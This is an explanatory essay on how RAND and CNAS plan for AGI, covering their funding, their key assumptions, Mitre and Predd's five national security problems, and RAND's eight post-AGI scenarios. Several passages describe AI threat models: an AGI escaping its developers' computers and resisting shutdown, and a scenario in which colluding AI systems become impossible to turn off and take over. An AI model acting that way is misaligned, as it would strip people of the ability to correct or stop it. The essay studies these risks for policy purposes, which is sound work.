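# How defense think tanks plan for artificial general intelligence

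## Who writes these frameworks and what they have to assume

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Since 2023 several defense think tanks, most of them American, have treated it as something governments should plan for before it exists. Their researchers list the problems AGI could cause, write scenarios, run crisis exercises and build mathematical models of a race between the United States and China.

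A defense think tank is a research organization, usually a nonprofit, that studies military and foreign policy for governments but isn't part of one. It has no power to make decisions, so any influence it has comes through officials who commission its studies, read its other papers, take part in its exercises or hire the people who run them.

### RAND and CNAS

RAND took in $469.7 million in fiscal year 2025, according to its *How We're Funded*. The Army, the Air Force, the Pentagon's central offices and other national security agencies supplied about $185 million of that. Its clients include the National Security Agency, the defense ministries of Britain, Japan, Denmark and the Netherlands, and Strategic Command, which runs the US nuclear forces. RAND also does a great deal of work unrelated to war, including $72.6 million of work for the US health department and related agencies.

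The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a far smaller Washington nonprofit, with 45 to 50 employees and a budget of $13.6 million in fiscal 2023, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded it in 2007. CNAS takes no institutional positions, and its authors speak only for themselves. So CNAS (2025) could publish a commentary that started from the view that no one knows whether AGI is possible and, about nine months later, a report premised on AGI's arrival.

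Former officials run both institutions. Jason Matheny, RAND's president and chief executive since July 2022, previously led White House policy on technology and national security and directed IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency (*Jason Matheny Biography*, 2023). He also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, according to CNAS's *Dr. Jason Matheny*. RAND (2026) still named him as its head in May 2026.

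Jim Mitre spent more than a decade in senior Pentagon posts and was executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy. At RAND he led the Global and Emerging Risks division, which houses its AGI work, until January 2026, when he became chief research officer, leading all of RAND's US-based research (RAND, 2026). Matan Chorev, formerly second in command of the State Department's policy planning staff, has headed the division since March (RAND, *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director*, 2026). Joel Predd, who with Mitre wrote the February 2025 paper on five hard national security problems, directs the division's AGI center, according to RAND. His associate director, Emma Borden, worked in the Pentagon's policy office until 2025 (RAND, *Emma Borden*).

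Richard Fontaine, the chief executive of CNAS, advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy and worked at the State Department and the National Security Council, according to Perry World House's *Richard Fontaine*. Paul Scharre, executive vice president and director of studies, is a former Army Ranger. He led the Pentagon team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, according to his introduction on the podcast 80,000 Hours. Jacob Stokes, deputy director of the Indo-Pacific program, served on Joe Biden's national security staff when Biden was vice president and later worked in Congress, according to CNAS's *Jacob Stokes*.

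The think tanks reach officials in fairly ordinary ways. RAND sends out a newsletter for "policy people", and its president appears before congressional committees. CNAS brings more than 800 people to its annual conference. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, RAND's AGI center has run "hundreds" of simulations for policymakers, executives, academics and foreign partners. The most direct route may be hiring. Robert Work ran CNAS in 2013 and 2014 and then became deputy secretary of defense. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that Work pioneered the use of AI in the US military in that job. Attendance and mailing lists measure reach, but it is much harder to show that a paper on AGI led an official to change a plan.

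These careers probably also affect which questions the papers address. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, the essay by Mitre and Predd that opened RAND's Substack on the subject, gives its key question as "How should the U.S. government respond to the potential emergence of AGI?" That is a natural question for people who used to prepare options for a secretary of defense. It treats the companies' work on AGI as an outside event, rather like an adversary's missile program, and leaves less room for asking whether anyone should build it.

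### What counts as AGI

Mitre and Predd describe AGI as human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) defines it in nearly the same way, as human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. RAND has also used a stricter definition. *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), an issue of its newsletter, defines AGI as AI that can perform "any intellectual task humans can perform". In *Infinite Potential*, a write-up of one of RAND's crisis exercises, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) mention other definitions based on how quickly a system could progress to superhuman ability. AI that is far better than humans at nearly every cognitive task is usually called superintelligence.

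Defining AGI with "a wide variety" rather than "any" can make its forecast date years earlier. Suppose, with invented dates, that by 2027 an AI system equals skilled people at programming, mathematics, legal drafting and intelligence analysis, but still misreads diagrams that a child could follow and loses track of projects that last for months. Engineers take until 2033 to fix both faults. A forecaster who uses the looser definition dates AGI to 2027 and one who uses the stricter definition dates it to 2033, though they may agree on all the facts. An official who hears that AGI is "likely by 2030" therefore learns little without knowing which definition the forecaster used.

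The looser wording also has a problem, because nobody can say exactly when a system has crossed the threshold. Mitre and Predd call that threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable". Any plan that starts with "when AGI arrives" has the same problem.

### Two assumptions

Every plan for AGI assumes something about how long there is to prepare. This timeline assumption covers both when AGI will arrive and how much warning there will be. A later arrival doesn't necessarily bring more warning. A government might have ten years and waste them because the last step came without visible signs, or have two years and use them well because it could see AGI approaching.

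A framework's decisiveness assumption is how large and lasting an advantage it assumes AGI gives the first state to have it. A first-mover advantage is any benefit of having a technology before one's rivals, and it may last a few weeks or for good. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes the strong form of the assumption, that the first state to reach AGI will enjoy an "overwhelming and enduring" lead. Frelinger and Mueller, both RAND researchers, think this belief drives an all-out race that endangers the United States.

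A weaker form holds that being first helps a country only as far as it can use the technology. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy or a military, then matters at least as much as invention. The two forms lead to quite different advice. If the first state wins everything, its rival has reason to sabotage or even attack it before it gets there, and caution seems hard to justify. If the lead is short or hard to use, a government can accept coming second, and might do better to spend its money on adoption and defenses.

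Assumptions about when AGI will arrive and how fast it will change the balance of power are independent. AGI could arrive in 2028, for example, but change the balance of power slowly.

### Asserting, stipulating and building in

Some authors simply assert that their assumptions are true. The headline of CNAS's *Putin and Musk are right*, a commentary about AI in general, continues "Whoever masters AI will run the world". AI companies do this too. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), opens by stating as fact that AI will reshape the balance of power among nations. Readers can at least recognize such assertions and ask for the evidence.

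To stipulate is to adopt a premise for analysis without claiming that it is true or likely. In its report on superpowers, CNAS openly stipulates a world where AGI is imminent or already exists, and makes no judgment about whether that will happen. It does not stipulate that AGI would be decisive, and argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. Stipulating is honest, but summaries and briefings may repeat the findings without the premise.

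Mitre and Predd take a position between the two. They accept AGI as a "technically credible possibility" but decline to name a date. They argue that a government that assumed AGI away would be "intellectually bankrupt" on the day it arrived. This is an argument for insurance, and it seems right, since a handful of researchers costs little compared with the possible loss. But it doesn't settle how much insurance to buy. The probability of AGI still matters for expensive or irreversible steps, such as cutting a rival off from technology or preparing to attack its data centers. The argument also has no bearing on whether the first state to have AGI would prevail.

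The third possibility is the hardest to notice because the assumption is built into the method and never stated. How easily that happens depends on the tool.

A problem list names the separate ways AGI could trouble a government, so that officials don't prepare for one and forget the rest. Writing one requires judging which problems to include, but not predicting when AGI will arrive. Readers may take a problem's inclusion as a sign that it is likely.

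A scenario set, such as RAND's 2025 set of eight, describes several futures, usually by varying a few factors, and explains what each would mean for policy. It can cover disagreement about whether being first is decisive by having the first mover win in some futures and fail in others. Anything that stays the same in every future is a hidden assumption, so a set about the world after AGI assumes that AGI arrives.

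A tabletop exercise is a structured discussion in which players respond to an invented crisis, usually in assigned government roles. Smith and colleagues describe RAND's version, in which 10 to 16 people spend two hours responding to a prepared scenario over two turns, with a facilitator who may play the National Security Advisor. The designers expect US policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises, because the effects are too uncertain for officials to legislate in advance. They may well be right, but the exercise can't test this expectation because it starts with a crisis already under way. It can show what information and powers officials would want in such a crisis, but it provides no evidence of how likely one is.

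A formal model treats states as players with a few choices and gives each outcome a payoff, a number representing how much the player values it. Analysts then calculate which choice serves each player best. The decisiveness assumption is one of these numbers. In an invented example, two equal states can each develop AGI carefully or race. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, it is certain to come first. Each racer also adds an independent 20 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

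Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 0. Against a careful rival, being careful has an expected value of 50 and racing has 80. Against a racing rival, being careful is worth 0 and racing is worth 32, because when both race they avoid disaster only 64 percent of the time. Both states therefore race. Now suppose first place is worth 55 and second place 45. Against a careful rival, being careful is still worth 50, but racing is worth only 44. Against a racing rival, being careful is worth 36 and racing 32, so both states are careful. The risk of disaster and the total at stake are the same in both versions, so the change in behavior comes entirely from the modeler's assumption about how much better it is to come first than second.

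### Who pays, and where the premise came from

Most of RAND's research begins when an agency wants a study, but the AGI work began inside RAND. Mitre and Predd date the initiative to December 2023, and in 2025 it belonged to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, according to RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). It has since become the Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence. RAND pays for the center's research from its own operating income and from gifts. Smith and colleagues name the donors behind their study, among them Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Jaan Tallinn, Longview and Founders Pledge. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz backs the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and started the foundation Good Ventures with his wife, Cari Tuna. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has long funded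 work on the dangers of AI and was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic.

The sums are large for this field. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023, to spend at Matheny's discretion, and praised his earlier work in government. It added $10.5 million that October (Open Philanthropy 2023). Matheny directed a further $6 million from Open Philanthropy to the Technology and Security Policy Center. Two gifts of $2.5 million each, recorded in Open Philanthropy (2024) and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*, bring the total to $27 million. The AGI center is not the stated purpose of any of the five gifts.

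Critics think that money of this kind, together with lobbying by AI companies, brought the idea of an AGI race to Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* makes this case most fully. It argues that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, policy circles adopted the view that AGI was near, would come suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. The article lists RAND among the institutions that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking, and notes that Open Philanthropy funded RAND and also made a $30 million grant to OpenAI. The companies' part is easier to document. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces the same theme through the companies'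 filings on the federal AI Action Plan, in which OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

Academic critics go further. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) cites Mitre and Predd's February 2025 paper as an example of narratives that present AGI as a tool of global dominance and so justify aggressive investment.

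The criticism treats two kinds of funder as one, though their interests differ. A company that wants contracts or lighter regulation gains from the claim that second place means defeat. A donor who fears catastrophe needs officials to take AGI seriously but has less reason to encourage a race, since racing would make people hurry. RAND gets much more money from the donors than from companies, which supplied only $2.9 million of its revenue in fiscal 2025, according to figures in its *How We're Funded*. Any donor influence should therefore show up more in the timeline assumption than in the decisiveness assumption. Frelinger and Mueller fit that pattern better than they fit the picture of a race lobby, because their strategy is meant to calm the race.

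RAND responds, in a statement printed with the center's work, that donors and grantors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations". The terms of the gifts give this some support, since Matheny decided where the money went. So does the fact that Transformer, one of the critics, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder too. But the critics' better point is about the choice of subject, which RAND's statement doesn't cover. Donors who care about AGI can fund a center to study it, and its researchers can reach all their conclusions freely without examining whether AGI deserves a center. That premise could still be true, but this kind of funding makes the large number of papers about AGI weak evidence that AGI is near.

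## RAND's five hard national security problems

On March 25, 2025, Jim Mitre asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if an AI company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, all as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), condenses the paper of the same title that he and Joel Predd had published in February. They think AGI could create five problems. It might produce a decisive weapon, shift power between states more gradually, help amateurs build dangerous weapons, or act as an independent force in the world, and the pursuit of it might start a conflict before anyone has it.

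If the world has 30 million programmers, the top 1 percent is 300,000 people, and the announced model would more than quadruple that supply overnight. People with these skills can find flaws in software and either exploit or repair them. Mitre said the model could disrupt the balance between attack and defense in cyberspace but didn't say which side would gain. The announcement would also come from a company. As The Washington Times (2025) pointed out in its report on the testimony, companies may reach AGI before governments do, so officials might have no more warning than the public. By late 2026, the example seemed much less hypothetical.

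Mitre was addressing the cybersecurity subcommittee, which probably explains why so many of his examples involve computer networks. The problems themselves are broader.

### A sudden edge or a slow one

RAND uses the term "wonder weapon" for an AGI-produced capability that would suddenly give its owner a decisive military edge. Mitre's example is a system so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's networks that it makes possible a "splendid first cyber strike", which would completely disable the enemy's ability to strike back in cyberspace. Cold War nuclear strategists called a first strike splendid if it left the enemy unable to retaliate.

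For the strike to work, an AGI system has to do the work of a very large number of expert hackers at once and find flaws that the enemy doesn't know about. The attacker then has to exploit them all at once, before the enemy can patch them. If the enemy gets a similar system a few weeks earlier than expected, it can find and fix its own flaws. If it keeps some of its tools on a network that the attacker never discovered, it can still hit back. The attacker also can't rehearse the whole strike on the real targets without giving it away, so a cautious leader might never trust it to work.

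Even complete success would leave the enemy's missiles in place. China and Russia have nuclear weapons, and a state with a secure second strike, meaning it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack, could still destroy the attacker's cities. A wonder weapon would therefore have to do much more than Mitre's example to be decisive against either country. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists more extreme candidates, including new weapons of mass destruction and defenses strong enough to undermine mutual assured destruction. It draws on Mitre and Predd's paper and on *Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. RAND later tested the wonder-weapon idea in its study of AI and four competitions in warfare.

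Mitre's next problem, systemic shifts, assumes almost the opposite about military power. He cites *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), in which the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that the ability to adopt a new technology matters more than inventing it first. Armed forces need money to adopt an invention and often have to reorganize around it. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, for example, but the American and Japanese navies made far more of them.

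In this account, many countries get access to AGI and their militaries gradually adopt it on a large scale, which changes the value of what they already own. Mitre says AGI could shift the balance in three contests: between hiding forces and finding them, between small numbers of precise weapons and large numbers of cheap ones, and between centralized and decentralized command. If AI made it easy to pick out a submarine from the noise of the ocean, a navy built around submarines would lose much of its strength, no matter who had invented the AI. The states that managed such changes best would gain influence, and the inventor might not be among them.

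The two accounts match the strong and weak forms of the decisiveness assumption, so they imply different spending priorities. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI improves fast enough, which would justify spending heavily to be first. If Horowitz's finding holds for AGI, the money should go to training, computing power for ordinary units, and new ways of organizing them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the RAND paper under the doctrine that advanced AI can give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. That fits Mitre and Predd's discussion of wonder weapons but not of systemic shifts.

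Both could be right about different capabilities. The obstacles Horowitz describes would matter a great deal for logistics, planning or fleets of drones, but less for a cyber strike, which a small team could launch without reorganizing an army. History gives some reason to doubt that even a spectacular invention settles much on its own. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet it didn't prevent the Soviet Union from dominating Eastern Europe or building a bomb. But Horowitz studied organizations made up of people, who learn slowly, and AGI might speed up the reorganizing as well. Mitre doesn't estimate how likely either outcome is, and a reader could use his list to justify either budget.

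### Amateurs, autonomous systems and rivals

Decisiveness matters much less for the problem of empowered nonexperts. Mitre describes AGI as a possible "malicious mentor" to someone who wants to cause mass harm but lacks the training. Unlike a textbook, it could explain why the last attempt failed and adapt the instructions to the equipment at hand. More people could then make a weapon of mass destruction or, in Mitre's example, virulent malware.

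Mitre concedes that knowing how to build such a weapon isn't enough to build it. Someone who wants to spread a disease still needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill. He argues that advances in related fields are lowering these barriers, and that AI agents may carry out some of the tasks. His argument is easiest to make for malware, because an AI system that can write the program has already built the weapon. Of the five problems, this one depends least on assumptions about when AGI arrives or who gets it first, because a model well short of AGI could cause this kind of harm, whichever country developed it.

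Mitre calls his next problem artificial entities. An AGI might act with enough autonomy and purpose to count as an independent actor in world affairs. He imagines a system with advanced programming skills that can "break out of the box", escaping the computers its developers control and operating across the internet. It might be misaligned, pursuing aims that its developers or operators did not intend. Nearly any aim could give it a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't achieve that aim once it is switched off. If it succeeded in resisting, the result would be loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down the system. Mitre cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 2023 Senate testimony for this extreme case.

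Defense ministries have few tools against an escaped AI system. Deterrence works by threatening something the other side values, and such a system has no cities or army to threaten. If an American company's system escaped and attacked Chinese networks, the Chinese government might also reasonably but mistakenly conclude that the US government had ordered the attack.

Mitre's last problem, instability, could occur even if AGI turned out to be impossible. Governments and companies race because they believe that AGI is feasible and that being first will bring an advantage, and each takes its rivals' spending as proof that it is right. A government that thinks it is about to lose the race permanently may build up its arms or attack before that happens. Mitre compares this to the nuclear arms race and argues that perceptions could become as important as the technology. RAND later published a volume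 on the problem, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, with Horowitz among the editors. One contributor is James Fearon, a political scientist best known for explaining why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off.

If perceptions matter that much, the planners' own work could add to the problem. Mitre writes only that AGI "might" enable wonder weapons. But Chinese analysts can read Senate testimony, and when a respected American institution describes such weapons as a serious possibility, a rival may think it has more to lose.

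### How solving one problem can worsen another

In a June 2025 talk, Mitre warned that progress on one of the risks could unintentionally make another worse, according to *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary by the defense research company NSI. Most of what Mitre describes is "wicked" in the sense used in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for managing advanced AI as a security threat. Wicked problems have ambiguous requirements, and their remedies often have unintended consequences. Protecting a developer against disloyal employees without ruining its productivity is one example. Patching a known flaw in the developer's computers is a "tame" problem because it has a clear test of success.

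A crash national program is a good test because one has been seriously proposed. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recounts that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Suppose Congress agreed and moved the leading companies' best researchers and chips into a guarded national laboratory, with orders to build AGI before China does.

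The program would aim to get any wonder weapon first, and it could well improve the odds. Government protection would also make the technology harder to steal. An earlier RAND study, cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined foreign governments from stealing their models. But the program might also spur China into a larger effort. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, argues that the United States might lose such a contest because AI now depends on the kind of huge construction projects China excels at. It cites China's plans to build 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035.

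On the problem of systemic shifts, the program looks harmful. Soldiers and companies can't learn to use a system they aren't allowed to see. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby argues that the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model than on which country puts AI to work across its economy. If he is right, a laboratory that drew the best engineers out of the private sector could build AGI first and still leave the country in a weaker position. The Lawfare article adds the political objection that a secret, militarized project would concentrate power in a few hands and deepen public suspicion of AI.

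Amateurs, by contrast, would have a harder time, because a terrorist couldn't get coaching from a model that never leaves a guarded building. This is probably the program's clearest benefit, though it lasts only until someone outside builds or steals a similar model.

A single laboratory could raise or lower the risk of loss of control. With no domestic competitors, it could stop for months to test a worrying model. But its orders would be to beat China, and secrecy would keep out most of the independent researchers who might notice a fault. The director would probably decide whether to stop based on how close China seemed to be, so an intelligence estimate that overstated China's progress could lead the laboratory to skip tests needlessly.

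Instability would almost certainly get worse. Beijing would take an announced program as a sign that the United States believes a decisive advantage is possible and intends to have it. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that rivals would respond to such a bid with sabotage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose, cites a war game in which the states that were falling behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The game is weak evidence about real governments, because players don't have to live with the wars they start, but the motive is easy to understand. The NonZero Newsletter puts the American lead at an estimated seven months and argues that China's incentive to strike first would rise if that lead persisted or widened as AI approached the power to confer "utter dominance".

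Whether the program is worth having depends on the decisiveness assumption. If AGI would give the first state to reach it lasting dominance, the program has the most to gain, but China also has the most to lose by waiting, so the danger of an attack is highest. If the advantage is small or brief, China has less reason to attack, but the program brings little benefit and still slows adoption. A strong belief in decisiveness can't justify the program by itself, because it implies a greater risk as well as a greater benefit.

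Tight limits on releasing new models would keep amateurs from getting dangerous help and give developers time to find faults, without signaling a bid for dominance. They would also slow adoption, perhaps more than the laboratory would, because the public would get nothing new. If China didn't adopt similar limits, American officials would soon worry that it might develop a wonder weapon first.

Mitre suggested that Congress could use the five problems as a "rubric" for judging how the next National Defense Strategy dealt with AGI. They suit this purpose because a proposal that looks attractive on one problem must also be judged on the others. But a rubric without weights can't be used to rank proposals. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a later RAND paper by Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), offers a partial order of priority. It argues that people can gain the benefits of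 AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives, and that building such a society requires enough stability among rival powers. On this view, a policy that greatly worsens instability also puts the other goals at risk, so the crash program would start at a serious disadvantage.

### What Washington and Beijing would want

In August 2025, Michael Chase, a China specialist who had worked on China policy at the Pentagon, and William Marcellino examined for RAND the incentives each of the five problems gave the United States and China to fight, compete or cooperate. They concluded that "at least some degree of cooperation" would probably help both countries avoid outcomes neither wants, according to RAND's newsletter. They don't expect cooperation to develop without deliberate and carefully judged diplomacy, and they see "an urgency now" to begin.

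The incentives to cooperate seem strongest where the threat comes from neither government. A homemade pathogen could kill people in Shanghai as easily as in Chicago, and an AI system beyond anyone's control would endanger the Chinese Communist Party along with everyone else. Each government would therefore gain if the other prevented these threats. They could exchange warnings about terrorist plots or agree on whom to call when a system escapes, and neither would have to give up a military advantage. But to explain how a model could help someone build a weapon, officials might have to reveal what their best models can do.

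Systemic shifts mostly give the two countries reasons to compete. Each wants its own economy and armed forces to adopt AI faster, and can pursue that without attacking the other. The competition could last for decades, as competition over industrial technology did.

Wonder weapons provide the strongest motive to fight, because a government that expected to lose its ability to retaliate would have little reason to wait. They also make cooperation harder to sustain, because governments can't rely on a rival's promise not to build one if they can't check it, and a cyber weapon is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

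Instability is harder to classify because fear of falling behind drives the two governments toward conflict, but both would lose from an accidental war. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and in 1963 they set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow while continuing to build missiles. The early dialogue that Chase and Marcellino call for would likewise require little of either country. It would be useful even if AGI never came, since the two countries could already misread each other over less advanced AI. The claim that dialogue is urgent assumes that AGI, or at least fear of it, might arrive fairly soon.

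### Plausible, profound, therefore plan

Mitre argues that the national security community should take AGI seriously and plan for it because its emergence is plausible and its consequences would be profound. He acknowledges that the pace of progress is uncertain and "hotly debated". The February paper's abstract describes the prospect of AGI as "shrouded in a cloud of uncertainty". On the podcast The Trajectory, Predd advised leaders to assume that AGI would be transformational if it came.

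*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how well the federal government could detect and respond to AI threats, had made this argument explicitly the year before: "A plausible threat to national security is worth taking seriously." To justify the word "plausible", it noted that a large share of top AI researchers found its assumptions plausible, including the assumption that progress could accelerate once AI systems can do AI research. Mitre's testimony offers less support. It mentions that leading companies are "in hot pursuit" of AGI, but that doesn't show they will achieve it.

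"Plausible" also sets no minimum probability, so it covers threats with a 1 percent chance of happening this decade as well as those with a 60 percent chance. In a hypothetical case where the difference matters, an AGI crisis would cost the United States $1 trillion, and a $20 million planning team would halve that loss. The team would be worth its price if the chance of the crisis were better than 1 in 25,000. A $100 billion crash program with the same effect would need a chance better than 1 in 5. Mitre's two premises justify the team but fall far short of justifying the program, which would also change the odds by alarming China.

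Other threats, such as a war over Taiwan or a pandemic worse than Covid-19, are also plausible and would have profound consequences. Senior officials have little free time, and they can't decide how to divide it using an argument that applies equally to all of these threats. The testimony doesn't compare AGI with any of the others.

RAND's fullest answer to this is *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025), which argues that national security leaders rarely get to choose their priorities. George W. Bush meant to reduce America's commitments abroad until the attacks of September 11, Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when revolutions broke out across the Arab world, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine upset Joe Biden's plan for a stable relationship with Moscow. AGI may likewise become the most pressing issue even for an official who dismisses it because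 other matters are more urgent.

This is a persuasive reason to have a plan ready, but the examples are all crises that happened. A fair assessment of planning would also count the many crises that governments prepared for but that never came. Chorev and Predd also observe that policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind all three events. If so, officials would have needed plans they could carry out, and another paper describing a possible danger might not have helped.

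In a video that RAND published with the testimony, Mitre makes two fairly modest requests. He wants national security officials to understand the state of the technology, which is harder than usual because the government isn't developing it. He also wants plans for contingencies such as a loss of control or a surprise Chinese lead. Both require few resources and would be useful under almost any forecast, so the lack of probabilities hardly matters.

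He also wants the government to look for military uses of AI, including "potential pathways to a wonder weapon", by giving operators enough computing power to experiment. That costs more and involves the trade-offs he warned about. The experiments could show that a wonder weapon is unrealistic, which would be useful to know. But a Pentagon search for one would look to an observer in Beijing very much like the race Mitre wants to avoid.

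## RAND's eight scenarios for the balance of power after AGI

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, July 2025) uses eight short scenarios to explore which countries would be stronger after AGI. Mitre and Predd's five problems describe what could go wrong, but don't address that question. Unlike the invented crises in RAND's tabletop exercises, the scenarios describe the final balance of power and leave out most of the events that lead to it.

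The lead author, Barry Pavel, spent almost 18 years in the Pentagon's policy office and then ran defense policy at the National Security Council under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, according to the Atlantic Council's *Barry Pavel*. He headed RAND's National Security Research Division when the report appeared. In May 2026, RAND gave the post to Anu Narayanan, who had been acting director.

### The 2023 forerunner

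In *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) had already sketched four futures that differed in who controlled AI development. In one, American companies lead with little regulation. In another, the US government fears a catastrophe and takes over the country's data centers, algorithms and talent. In a third, called "Chinese Surprise", Huawei, Baidu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announce a breakthrough after Western officials had played down China's progress. In the last, governments, companies and universities build and test AI through an international consortium. The paper was about near-term AI and mentioned AGI only as a later possibility.

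The 2025 report departs from two judgments in the earlier paper. In 2023, the experts consulted for that paper agreed that China was "highly unlikely" to produce a major new advance, though it might do better than the United States at putting existing AI to use. The paper also said that AI had no obvious chokepoint, because data and computing power were widely available. The 2025 report treats advanced chips as a possible chokepoint, and China builds its own AGI in several of the new scenarios. The judgments changed in the 20 months between the two papers, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on any one panel's view of what is likely.

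### Assumption-based planning

Pavel and colleagues drew on assumption-based planning, a method RAND developed for the US Army. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) traces the method to Army 21, an exercise that looked up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been extending current trends, but trends predict little over such long periods. After the Soviet empire collapsed, even the near future became hard to predict from trends.

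The method starts with an existing plan. Planners list what the plan assumes about the future, then pick out the assumptions that matter most and that events could overturn. In a later book with the same title, *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls these assumptions "load-bearing" and "vulnerable". His example is a plan for dinner for two on a restaurant patio, which depends on warm weather, a free table and a car that has been acting up.

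For each weak assumption, the planner looks for a signpost, a warning that the assumption is failing, such as a forecast of rain. A shaping action, such as reserving the table, makes the assumption more likely to hold. A hedging action, such as asking a neighbor in advance whether you could borrow a car, prepares for its failure. To find hedging actions, Dewar and his coauthors recommended inventing a believable world in which the assumption has already failed and planning for that world as if it were certain.

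Pavel and colleagues had no plan to test, so they worked mostly in the opposite direction, inventing scenarios first and then listing what would have to be true for each to come about. Because the academic literature was thin, they also read public statements by companies, journalists and technologists. After drafting some scenarios, they interviewed 26 people, including AI researchers, writers on geopolitics and former policymakers, for about an hour each and then revised the set.

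The interviewees saw a different set of scenarios from the one RAND published. The interviewees' scenarios differed in whether people succeeded in governing AGI, and ranged from a "New Renaissance" of scientific discovery to an anarchy in which nonstate actors have AGI. Many of the experts said the outcome would depend on how centralized development was, meaning how few actors could build AGI. They resisted the idea that the United States would simply win or lose.

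The centralization of AGI development became the main variable, partly because the experts stressed it and partly because the US government can influence it. Export controls on chips limit the number of developers, and publicly funding only a few laboratories would do the same. Centralization also depends on technology. If AGI needs enormous data centers, few developers can afford to build it, but a breakthrough that made training cheap would let in many more. Since a trained model is software, its owner can distribute it worldwide by uploading it.

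RAND's eight scenarios cover two situations, a tight race among several AGI developers and a clear lead for one. Each situation has four scenarios, one for each outcome: the United States gains power, its adversaries gain power, both lose power, or AGI development stops.

### The eight futures

The United States gains in two of the eight scenarios. In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI. American and allied organizations adopt it faster, and limits on access to chips and data keep China and Russia from making full use of their own systems. This outcome depends on allies cooperating on those limits, and on AGI helping defenders as much as attackers, which makes it fairly safe to let AGI spread.

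"The New '90s" assumes that AGI helps attackers more than defenders because it finds flaws in software more easily than it fixes them. The US government therefore takes direct control of development. Other countries fall more than a year behind in building AGI and years behind in using it, and Washington decides who gets access. The United States gains far more than anyone else, provided that it needs little foreign help and can keep the technology from rivals.

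China is the main winner in two others. In "Cold War 2", China and the United States try to cut each other off from the resources for AGI, both fail, and they end up with roughly equal systems. The report counts this as a gain for China because the United States loses its clear economic and military edge. The result depends on AGI being expensive enough to shut out most other countries, but not so difficult that the United States can shut out China.

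In "Authoritarian Advantage", China leads in adopting AGI and wins influence in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East by offering surveillance technology and investment. The United States struggles with unemployment, disinformation and unrest. The scenario depends on the assumption that AGI suits authoritarian governments, partly because it could give a dictator the honest advice that frightened subordinates won't. That reason holds only if the AI's advice is truthful, and a regime that trains its own AI could easily end up with one that tells it what it wants to hear.

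In "The Wild Frontier", governments on both sides lose power, largely because AGI is cheap and spreads through theft, open release and easy copying. Companies, criminals and political radicals gain abilities that only states had before, and governments exhaust themselves responding. Reckless developers also release dangerous systems, some of which damage critical infrastructure.

In "The AGI Coup," a few companies rush to build superhuman systems, which pursue their own aims. The systems work together and become so essential that people can't turn them off, even after noticing the misbehavior. The systems gain at the expense of every government and most of humanity. The scenario requires safeguards to fail and the systems to collude on a much larger scale than researchers have demonstrated. RAND says it doesn't try to explain how the takeover would happen.

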